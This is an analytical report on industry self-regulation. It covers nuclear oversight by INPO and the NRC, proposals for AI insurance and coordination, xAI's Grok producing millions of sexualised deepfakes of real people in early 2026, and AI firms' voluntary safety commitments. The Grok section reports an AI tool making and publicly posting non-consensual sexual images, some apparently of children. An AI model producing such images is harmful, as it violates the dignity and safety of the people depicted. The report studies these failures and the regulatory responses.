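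INPO can advise a utility, embarrass its executives and raise its costs. Only the NRC can order it to stop.

### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a numbered history of the warnings its managers had received. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the history to the NRC (Austin 1988), so outsiders could read a record that INPO would normally have kept private.

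| Date | Who acted | What they did | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO | Told top executives that performance was declining | Drew up an improvement plan |
| January 1986 | INPO | Gave the lowest grade, 5 | Reacted defensively |
| June 1986 | NRC | Fined the company $200,000 | Drew up a more comprehensive plan |
| November 1986 | INPO, NRC | Grade of 4; NRC's chairman met the chief executive privately | Reorganised its nuclear managers |
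| March 1987 | NRC | Ordered the plant to shut down | Blamed mainly the plant's operators |
| September 1987 | INPO | Gave a 5 again | Announced another reorganisation |
| January 1988 | INPO | Wrote to the board and asked for copies to go to outsiders | President resigned about three weeks later |

The order followed a tip from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired in late 1986 to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers complained to managers, and when nothing improved, they went to the NRC. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that the agency received the information on 24 March 1987 and issued its order a week later. Operators had been sleeping on duty. Witnesses in the company's own investigation also described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when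 everybody in the room was asleep.

The legal basis for the order was that the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). In September 1987 the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, rebuked the company's executives and told them they would not be restarting soon, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1987).

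Pate blamed head office, where managers had played down problems for years. He had warned the board in August 1987 that the company's recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC without changing how the company ran its reactors. In his January letter, he called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and asked the company to give copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. The letters show that Pate asked the company to give the NRC the damaging information and that Austin did so, whereas *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* attributes the fall of the company's top executives to INPO leaking it.

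The $1.25 million fine was the largest in the NRC's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). In *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, Stello (1988), the NRC's executive director for operations, also sought action against the individual operators. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the commission let the plant restart in April 1989, after its staff concluded that the company had dealt with the "root causes". Two years without the plant's electricity must have cost its owners far more than the fine.

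INPO had identified the company's weak management 27 months before the shutdown but could not make the company change. Insurance did not force a change either, although the insurer, NEIL, could see the bad grades all along. At NEIL's request, the company had arranged in November 1984 for it to receive every INPO report. INPO also depended on the company for information. When it asked in December 1987 to read the interviews with the operators, the company first refused and agreed only after Pate insisted. The NRC's inspectors had also missed the sleeping, but the NRC had the power to close the plant.

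### Why persuasion needs something behind it

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described good enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most dealings with firms take place, the regulator advises and persuades. If a firm does not respond, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence, and at the top revokes it. The regulator climbs only as far as the firm's resistance requires, and comes back down once the firm cooperates.

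Starting at the bottom avoids antagonising managers who already want to comply. The steps above show more calculating managers what will happen if they resist. The middle steps matter because a regulator that could only close plants would rarely dare to do so, and firms would know it.

In the nuclear industry, INPO does much of the persuading, and the NRC supplies the stronger enforcement higher up the pyramid. The NRC is a regulatory backstop, a public authority that can step in when self-regulation fails. Neil Gunningham and Rees argued in *Industry Self-Regulation* (1997) that a standing threat of more government regulation helps sustain a scheme like this. They also stressed "industrial morality", a shared sense among managers of how a responsible firm behaves.

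Peach Bottom is good evidence that persuasion can fail without a sanction. It is weaker evidence for the theory's other claim, that persuasion usually works because the sanction exists, since utilities that quietly obeyed INPO left no public record of why. Confidentiality still has a purpose, because plant staff will speak more freely to inspectors who do not pass everything to the NRC. If INPO passed everything on, managers would have a reason to hide bad news, just as heavy punishment gives a food company a reason to stop testing.

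The commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill considered a body like INPO for oil drillers before it recommended that they copy Responsible Care. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any such body in addition to strong federal regulation.

### How much safer the plants became

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have averaged around 90% since the early 2000s, mainly because they break down less and refuel faster. In its part of the *Tenth National Report*, INPO says that safety systems have become more reliable and that far fewer plants get low grades, though it gives no figures. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns.

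Every nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with its members. The 1996 meat rule has the same problem. Much else also changed. The NRC imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and from the late 1990s a few large companies bought plants from smaller owners. Jeff Place, INPO's own vice-president for strategy, said in Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that "the utility teams deserve the bulk of the credit".

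The absence of another meltdown since 1979 is weaker evidence of improved safety than it seems, because a single accident is a poor guide to the earlier risk. American power reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by 1979 and have run for more than 4,500 since. If the earlier risk was one meltdown in 500 reactor-years, the chance of having none since 1979 without any improvement would be about 0.01%, so the plants must have become safer. If the earlier risk was one in 3,000, that chance would be 22%.

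### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through cracks for years and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick had been holding in water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started to lose its coolant and would have depended on its emergency systems to stay safe.

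The owner, FirstEnergy, had seen acid deposits on the lid but had not cleaned them all off. Rust clogged air filters inside the building so fast that workers sometimes had to replace them every day or two. INPO and the NRC both inspected the plant during these years, and neither found the hole.

Similar reactors had developed cracks, and in late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for an inspection by the end of December. FirstEnergy objected, and the agency let the reactor run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had done so largely to spare the company expense. FirstEnergy paid a $5.45 million fine in 2005, more than four times the Peach Bottom fine.

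INPO had known that something was wrong at Peach Bottom but lacked the power to act. At Davis-Besse, the NRC hesitated to use its power. An industry advisory group and INPO's staff later produced INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, but better principles do not help much if the regulator hesitates to order a shutdown because of the cost.

The NRC may now be relying more heavily on INPO, as it cuts back oversight and speeds up licensing on instructions from the White House. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended a plan for fewer plant inspections by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is strong, and told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If Ayres and Braithwaite are right, this is risky, because the utilities' good behaviour may depend partly on NRC oversight.

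New companies are also less keen on INPO than the utilities are. The Department of Energy is helping nine companies test new reactors, but when Camacho wrote in April 2026, only one of them, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee very small reactors. Oklo hoped to join. TerraPower, which is not one of the nine, became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). Most of the companies that have not joined are young and have designs but no reactors. They have never had an accident or a costly shutdown to learn from, and they see INPO's requirements as an expense.

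### An INPO for AI

Bhardwaj thinks frontier AI developers are hostages of each other too. He wants them to evaluate one another's models before release, share safety information, agree on red lines and let independent bodies audit them, with the state as "background enforcer". He warns that companies could use safety as a pretext to slow down rivals or head off binding law, and that a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, are much easier to hide than a nuclear plant. He concludes that private coordination works only inside a wider system of verification and public authority.

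*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* has a more detailed plan. The law would require the few developers at the frontier to insure themselves for perhaps $2 billion or more against named catastrophes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or a biological attack. A captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, would not count, because it would do little to restrain its parent. The developers could form a mutual like NEIL. If they didn't, the government would make insurance companies offer the cover jointly, at a higher price. The author works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, although the mutual he argues for would probably have a monopoly.

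He acknowledges that insurers would not sell this cover unprompted. From talking to them, he estimates that a few might offer up to several hundred million dollars of it at an annual premium of 6–10% of the sum insured, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He also concedes that insurance works through lawsuits, so it is poorly suited to harms that are spread thinly or hard to trace to one firm.

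How well either plan would travel depends on how far AI resembles nuclear power.

The small number of firms is the most encouraging part of the comparison. A few dozen utilities built INPO, and fewer companies than that train frontier models. But Chinese developers would have to take part, and so would companies that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nuclear operators did form a world association after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and INPO now works with plants in China.

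Inspectors can find every reactor, and shutting one down removes its most serious danger. Outsiders cannot easily tell what an AI developer is running on its own computers. Once a company has released an open-weight model, regulators cannot recall the copies, so they lose their strongest sanction, the shutdown order, against the firms that might need it.

It is harder to judge whether developers share a fate. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, there is no direct evidence, because AI has not had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island. Unlike the utilities of 1979, developers compete for the same customers. If an accident at one company cost a rival $500 million in lost trust but brought it $600 million in business from that company's departing customers, the rival would gain $100 million. Fear of an industry-wide ban would change that calculation, but only for executives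 who think a ban is likely.

Insurers can send an engineer to rate a reactor against decades of records. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, and models change within months. This may matter less than it seems, because insurers also refused to cover early nuclear plants until the government stepped in. An insurer that cannot price a risk can also still refuse to cover a firm that lacks basic precautions. Insurance has little to offer for the very largest disasters, since the paper puts the limit of what commercial insurers can cover at about $20 billion.

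The last condition is an existing regulator, and here the two industries differ most. The NRC was licensing reactors before INPO existed. No American agency licenses frontier models, and the promise of outside auditors in the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. An insurance mandate would supply some of the missing compulsion, but Congress or a state would have to pass it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also takes seriously the worry that successful private oversight could keep the government from building its own expertise in AI. The government already had expertise in nuclear power when INPO was founded, yet the NRC's chairman is already citing the industry's good conduct as a reason to inspect it less.

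## Grok and sexual deepfakes: when one AI company drops a common safeguard

By late 2025 the large AI companies' image tools generally refused to turn a photograph of a real person into a sexual picture. This was close to a common safety rule, although no body like INPO had written it or could enforce it. The refusals sometimes failed, but most of these companies had done the work of building them and accepted that they would irritate some users. Elon Musk's company xAI did much less to stop its chatbot, Grok, from making such pictures for users of X, the social network Musk also controls.

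### Eleven days of images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, and Grok posted the results publicly on X. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the surge in requests to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, he also reposted one of Bill Gates.

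The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those appeared to be women. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts over nine days, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women.

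The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, produced a higher estimate of about 3 million sexualised images for 29 December to 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH used an AI tool to sort a sample of 20,000 images, judged 12,995 of them sexualised, and scaled that share up to the 4.6 million images Grok had made.

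The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and software that misjudges ages could put it outside that range. CCDH's definition of a sexualised image also included swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH did not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who do not exist, so 3 million is not the number of victims. But if only a tenth of the images showed real people without their consent, that would still be 300,000 images in 11 days.

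xAI had few people whose job was to prevent this. The law scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's users at 83.5 million a month by the end of that year.

### How one company can undo the others' refusals

In the 20-firm example at the start, the two careless firms were equally dangerous whatever the other 18 did. Image tools can be different, because someone turned away by one company can try another. Economists call this leakage, as when a country taxes pollution and its factories move abroad.

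Suppose ten companies offer image tools, and users ask each one for 100,000 sexual deepfakes a month. If nine companies refuse and nobody switches, the tenth still makes 100,000 images, so the refusals prevent 90% of the harm. If half of the refused users go to the tenth company, it makes 550,000 images and the refusals prevent 45%. If all of them go, the refusals prevent nothing, and the tenth company free rides on them by taking the users the others turned away.

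The Grok episode is weaker evidence for leakage than it first appears, because the estimates count what Grok posted and do not show whether ChatGPT or Google's Gemini had already refused the same users. Requests surged after Musk's post, which suggests that many users had not tried those tools first. They were probably already on X and joined in with something they saw there. If so, most of the harm came from new demand that xAI created, and the other companies' refusals still worked on their own users. Leakage would probably show up more clearly if one company stayed lax for years, because users would have time to learn where to go, whereas Grok's tool was open to everyone for about two weeks.

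xAI may still have profited from the attention. Vergnolle cites a Le Monde report from March 2026 that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

### What a large platform added

Sexual deepfakes are much older than Grok. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* traces the technology's spread back to 2017 and reports that people have downloaded pornographic deepfake apps hundreds of millions of times. "Nudify" apps and websites exist to undress people in photographs, and open-weight image models run on a user's own computer, where no company can refuse a request. One could therefore argue that xAI's laxity changed little, since anyone who wanted such a picture could already get one.

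That is probably true of the most determined users. But The New York Times found that Grok's output over a few days surpassed the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. People who use a nudify site have to find it, often pay, and then post the picture themselves if they want others to see it. On X, the photograph, the tool and the audience were in the same place, and the tool was free at first. X had 112 million monthly users in the EU alone when the European Commission classed it as a very large platform in 2023. Jokes by X's owner also made the practice look acceptable, which no anonymous website could have done.

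The difference affects how useful a safeguard at a large company is. Refusals at X would have stopped people who were willing to type a sentence but not to look for a disreputable website. Judging by the numbers, there were many more of them than there were men with a grudge who would have used an open-weight model anyway.

### Two weeks of pressure

| Date in January 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
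|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Gave X until 9 January to explain itself |
| 5–9 | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its records on Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 9 | xAI | Limited the editing of existing images to paying users |
| 10–11 | Indonesia, then Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation |
| 14 | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation into xAI |
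| 14 | X | Restricted Grok's ability to undress real people |
| 26 | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation |

xAI's first restriction achieved little, and Engadget wrote that it "merely turned it into a premium feature". It may have put off some users who did not want to pay or to leave a payment record. The second restriction went to the problem itself, two weeks after the flood began. Malaysia lifted its block later that month. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) attributes the end of some bans to the new safety measures.

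The new restrictions did not fully work either. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

xAI faced legal pressure as well as public outrage. It introduced its first restriction on the day of Ofcom's deadline, and Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Indonesia and Malaysia also blocked Grok. It is unclear how xAI would have responded to outrage alone, since Musk had at first joined in the trend.

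Private companies with power over X did less. Three US senators asked Apple and Google on 9 January to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both apps stayed available. The app stores could have pressured X as supermarkets pressured California's lettuce companies. But removing X would have cut off a very large number of people who had done nothing wrong, and Apple and Google had their own relations with Musk to consider.

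Blocking a whole service raises the same difficulty. Sarah Rogers of the US State Department accused the British government of contemplating a "Russia-style X ban", according to City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X*, and Musk accused the government of looking for an excuse to censor. Their objection has some force, because a government that can block a network within days, without a finding against it, can also do so for worse reasons. That is part of why British and European investigators must follow slower procedures.

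Pressure also worked unusually well because the harm was easy to see and trace. Grok's own account posted the pictures publicly under its name. X was also open to pressure through its advertisers, business customers and famous owner. A nudify site with an anonymous operator has none of these, and a newspaper article about it may even bring it customers.

### Investigations without a decision

On 12 January the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the public and the victims would not accept any delay in Ofcom's investigation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open when the regulator updated it on 14 October, nine months later. Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding, which must come before any final decision or fine and which X has a right to answer in full.

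During its investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X. This fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation. X fixed it, and Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material.

The UK's Online Safety Act was written mainly for services where users share content with one another. It covered Grok's posts on X, but it did not let Ofcom investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app and website. Ofcom reports that the company, now called SpaceXAI, nevertheless blocked people from using the app and website to make or view images of real people in revealing clothes. The company later stopped people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography there.

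So a regulator that could not legally compel the company still persuaded it to act. Persuasion is the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, and Ofcom's open case against X at the time probably helped. But a company can limit its concessions to the country that asked for them, as SpaceXAI did with pornography.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), one question is whether X should have sent the Commission a risk assessment of Grok's functions before adding them. Such a duty applies before anyone is harmed, like the preventive controls in food law.

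Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. In one of them, X classed the spread of child abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or closely related to it, so X had no right to leave it out. Her study also casts doubt on self-assessment, since a company that grades its own risks, much as chemical companies in Responsible Care graded their own progress, can leave out the worst one. The reports were public, so the Commission could have noticed the omission before the scandal.

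The case was still pending in early December 2026. The Commission had opened an earlier case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later for misleading verification badges, poor advertising records and restricting researchers' access to data. The flood of sexual deepfakes from Grok began less than four weeks after that fine. If the Grok case also takes two years, a decision will come in early 2028.

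California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days after opening his investigation. People have also sued the company. Vergnolle cites allegations that xAI trained Grok on child abuse material and failed to use "industry-standard guardrails". If a court accepted the claim about guardrails, the voluntary practices of careful firms would help set the standard of care for the rest, which is how Varian thought a negligence rule could work.

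### A law about removal

The main American statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, a duty the Federal Trade Commission enforces. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to comply, so the removal duty was not yet in force when Grok's images spread.

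The Act would have helped individual victims but done little to stop so many images being made. At CCDH's rate, Grok made about 550,000 sexualised images every 48 hours. Each victim would have had to find the picture, report it and wait while other people copied it. The Act regulates publishing and does not require an image tool to refuse a request. It is also less clear who the publisher is when a user requests an image and the company's own chatbot posts it. City AM noted a similar uncertainty in British law.

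Britain has moved towards prevention. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

### The European ban

On 15 January 2026, the day after X's second restriction, 57 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on AI nudity apps, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). The ban took effect on 2 December, nearly 11 months later. That was slower than xAI's two weeks but fast for European legislation, partly because the EU was already amending its AI Act for other reasons. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban, and national governments and the Parliament added it in early 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

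The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) reports that companies may not sell AI systems in the EU whose purpose is to make sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material. They also may not sell any AI system without reasonable safety measures to prevent users from making either. The first rule targets nudify apps, while the second covers general tools such as Grok and makes a previously voluntary restraint a legal duty for every company that serves Europeans. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover.

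Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it had not enforced the old one. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP who helped design the ban, told Entrevue that the Commission had lacked the tools and perhaps the determination, so he wanted to ban the technology itself. Vergnolle is probably right about X, which the Digital Services Act already covered. But the act's duty to assess risks applies only to very large platforms, and most nudify sites are far too small to qualify.

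Those sites have been the hardest to regulate. The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. One day is too short to test a law, although the operators had known the date for months. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the regulators to enforce the AI Act, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments.

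Even a fully staffed regulator would struggle with an operator outside Europe who hides his name. Like the food company worth only $5 million, he has little to lose, and a fine of €35 million is unlikely to deter someone nobody can find. The ban should work better on large companies, which have offices, revenue and other products to protect. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, told Entrevue that it should "at least force large companies to think more about protective measures". One large company apparently produced more of these images in a few days than the specialist sites had collected, so restraining large companies alone could prevent a great deal of harm.

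For the smaller sites, the Commission has turned to the companies that lead users to them. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports that on the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps from spreading. Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights group Witness wants authorities to include payment services too. A site that disappears from search results and cannot take card payments loses most of its casual users, even if nobody identifies its owner. Open-weight models that people have already downloaded work without an app store or a payment company, so the ban can only reach the people who use them to make the images.

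## AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

xAI had promised to be careful. In May 2024, nineteen months before Grok filled X with sexual images, the company agreed at a summit in Seoul to a set of safety commitments that most of its main rivals also accepted. So Grok's maker belonged to the industry's voluntary scheme. The commitments of 2023 and 2024 had no INPO to inspect the companies and no way to expel one, so outsiders have had to judge from published documents how well the companies kept them.

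### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the announcement. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They agreed to protect unreleased model weights from theft and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They also agreed to develop ways to identify AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, research harms to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

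The White House's July 2023 voluntary commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, while the September version covered models more powerful than each company's own best model. The companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House set no penalties for breaking the commitments and did not assign anyone to check compliance.

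The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. These asked more of companies than earlier commitments had. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and check how close its models were to them. Before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework explaining which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A company that could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds would not develop or deploy the model.

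The White House commitments had included no such promise to stop. But each company set its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and could change its approach if it publicly explained why.

Sixteen companies initially agreed to the Seoul commitments, including Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai). Four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Mistral and xAI agreed to the Seoul commitments but not to the White House ones, and Apple did the reverse. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese makers of open-weight models, agreed to neither.

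At the first of these summits, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. Journalists could find this out because the developers had promised a specific action and somebody was waiting for it. Most of the White House commitments named no specific action and had nobody waiting for one.

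### Checking the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had made the commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company paid outsiders who reported flaws. A company got a point on a question only if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest.

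The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, then Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The commitments differed just as widely.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Identify AI-generated content | 92% | 1 |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | 0 |
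| Research harms to society | 55% | 0 |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 0 |
| Test models for dangers | 35% | 6 |
| Work on society's greatest problems | 35% | 5 |
| Let outsiders report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protect model weights | 23% | 10 |

The highest score overstates the industry's performance, because half the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The lowest score depends on Palantir, which gets full marks for protecting model weights in the paper's table but none in its text. Without Palantir's points, the average falls to 17%, the figure in the abstract, and 11 companies score zero.

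All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helped to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had shared unpublished information with the government, and only those two had tested for every danger on the White House's list. Companies seem to have kept promises that helped sell their products more reliably than promises that cost money or exposed faults. This is what one would expect from the free-rider argument, but the evidence is thin, because a company may also have good reasons to say little about how it protects its model weights.

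Wang and colleagues point out that only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A zero can therefore mean either that a company did nothing or that it did the work without publishing it. A point shows little more than that a document exists. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-protection groups, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also cannot show what the pledges changed, because nobody scored the companies before they signed.

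The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Members of Responsible Care, by contrast, had polluted more than comparable nonmembers. The two results are hard to compare because King and Lenox measured emissions while Wang and colleagues measured paperwork, and large developers have more staff to produce it. Many of the low scorers also built few models of their own, so promises about model weights made little sense for them.

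### Frameworks and grades

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. By late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve, so 12 of the 20 companies in the Seoul scheme had kept its most easily checked promise, to publish one. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI on its own devices, and six had published nothing. Two of those six, Mistral and Zhipu, still had no framework by June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

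A published framework may still commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve frameworks and concluded that their commitments were often too vague to show whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18%, while a company that copied the best practice of every rival would score 54%. It is encouraging that at least one company already follows each practice needed to close this gap, so cost alone cannot explain why the others do not.

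The most recent broad ratings are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | In the Seoul scheme | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes | Yes |
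| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Yes | No |

Seven of the nine companies had accepted the Seoul commitments, including the highest and lowest scorers. xAI had a framework but scored below two companies that had none. Reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nobody in the company had clear authority to act when a model crossed one.

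The grades partly measure agreement with the institute that publishes them. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, and it campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute also organised. Mistral did not answer the survey. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the company said the report's framework did not suit the way it develops its open-weight models. That is a fair complaint about some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework after promising one.

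A different kind of test gives some support to the low marks for makers of open-weight models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in December on a tracker of how leading models behave when they carry out tasks by themselves as agents. The tracker found large differences between them, and open-weight models did worst.

### Promises that depend on rivals

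In May 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, warned in its *AI Safety Newsletter #36* that companies could break voluntary safety policies without serious consequences and that the profit motive could weaken even well-meant ones. It called for binding law instead. Within two years, two leading developers had changed their safety policies to take their rivals' behaviour into account.

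In April 2025, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would increase the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, and would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

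Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, it had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the policy's introduction, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Bengio had described the same competitive erosion to Canadian MPs, but here a careful company used it as a justification. In January 2026, Amodei had warned that rivals could profit by dropping their classifiers.

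Anthropic's new policy retreats from its earlier commitments and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute still judged it the most detailed of the frameworks and credited it with outside reviews, but they wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". They also judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had backslid. They summarized the position at all the developers as "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices", and they expected this to encourage a race to the bottom.

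The companies' argument is reasonable if only one firm acts on it. Suppose a careless developer has a 5% yearly chance of causing a disaster and ten careful ones have a 0.1% chance each. The industry's yearly risk is then 5.9%. If one careful firm relaxes until its own chance is 1%, the total rises to 6.8%, and that firm can truthfully say that most of the danger was already there. If all ten reason the same way, the total rises to 14.1%. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk might permit each of these ten decisions, although together they would more than double that risk.

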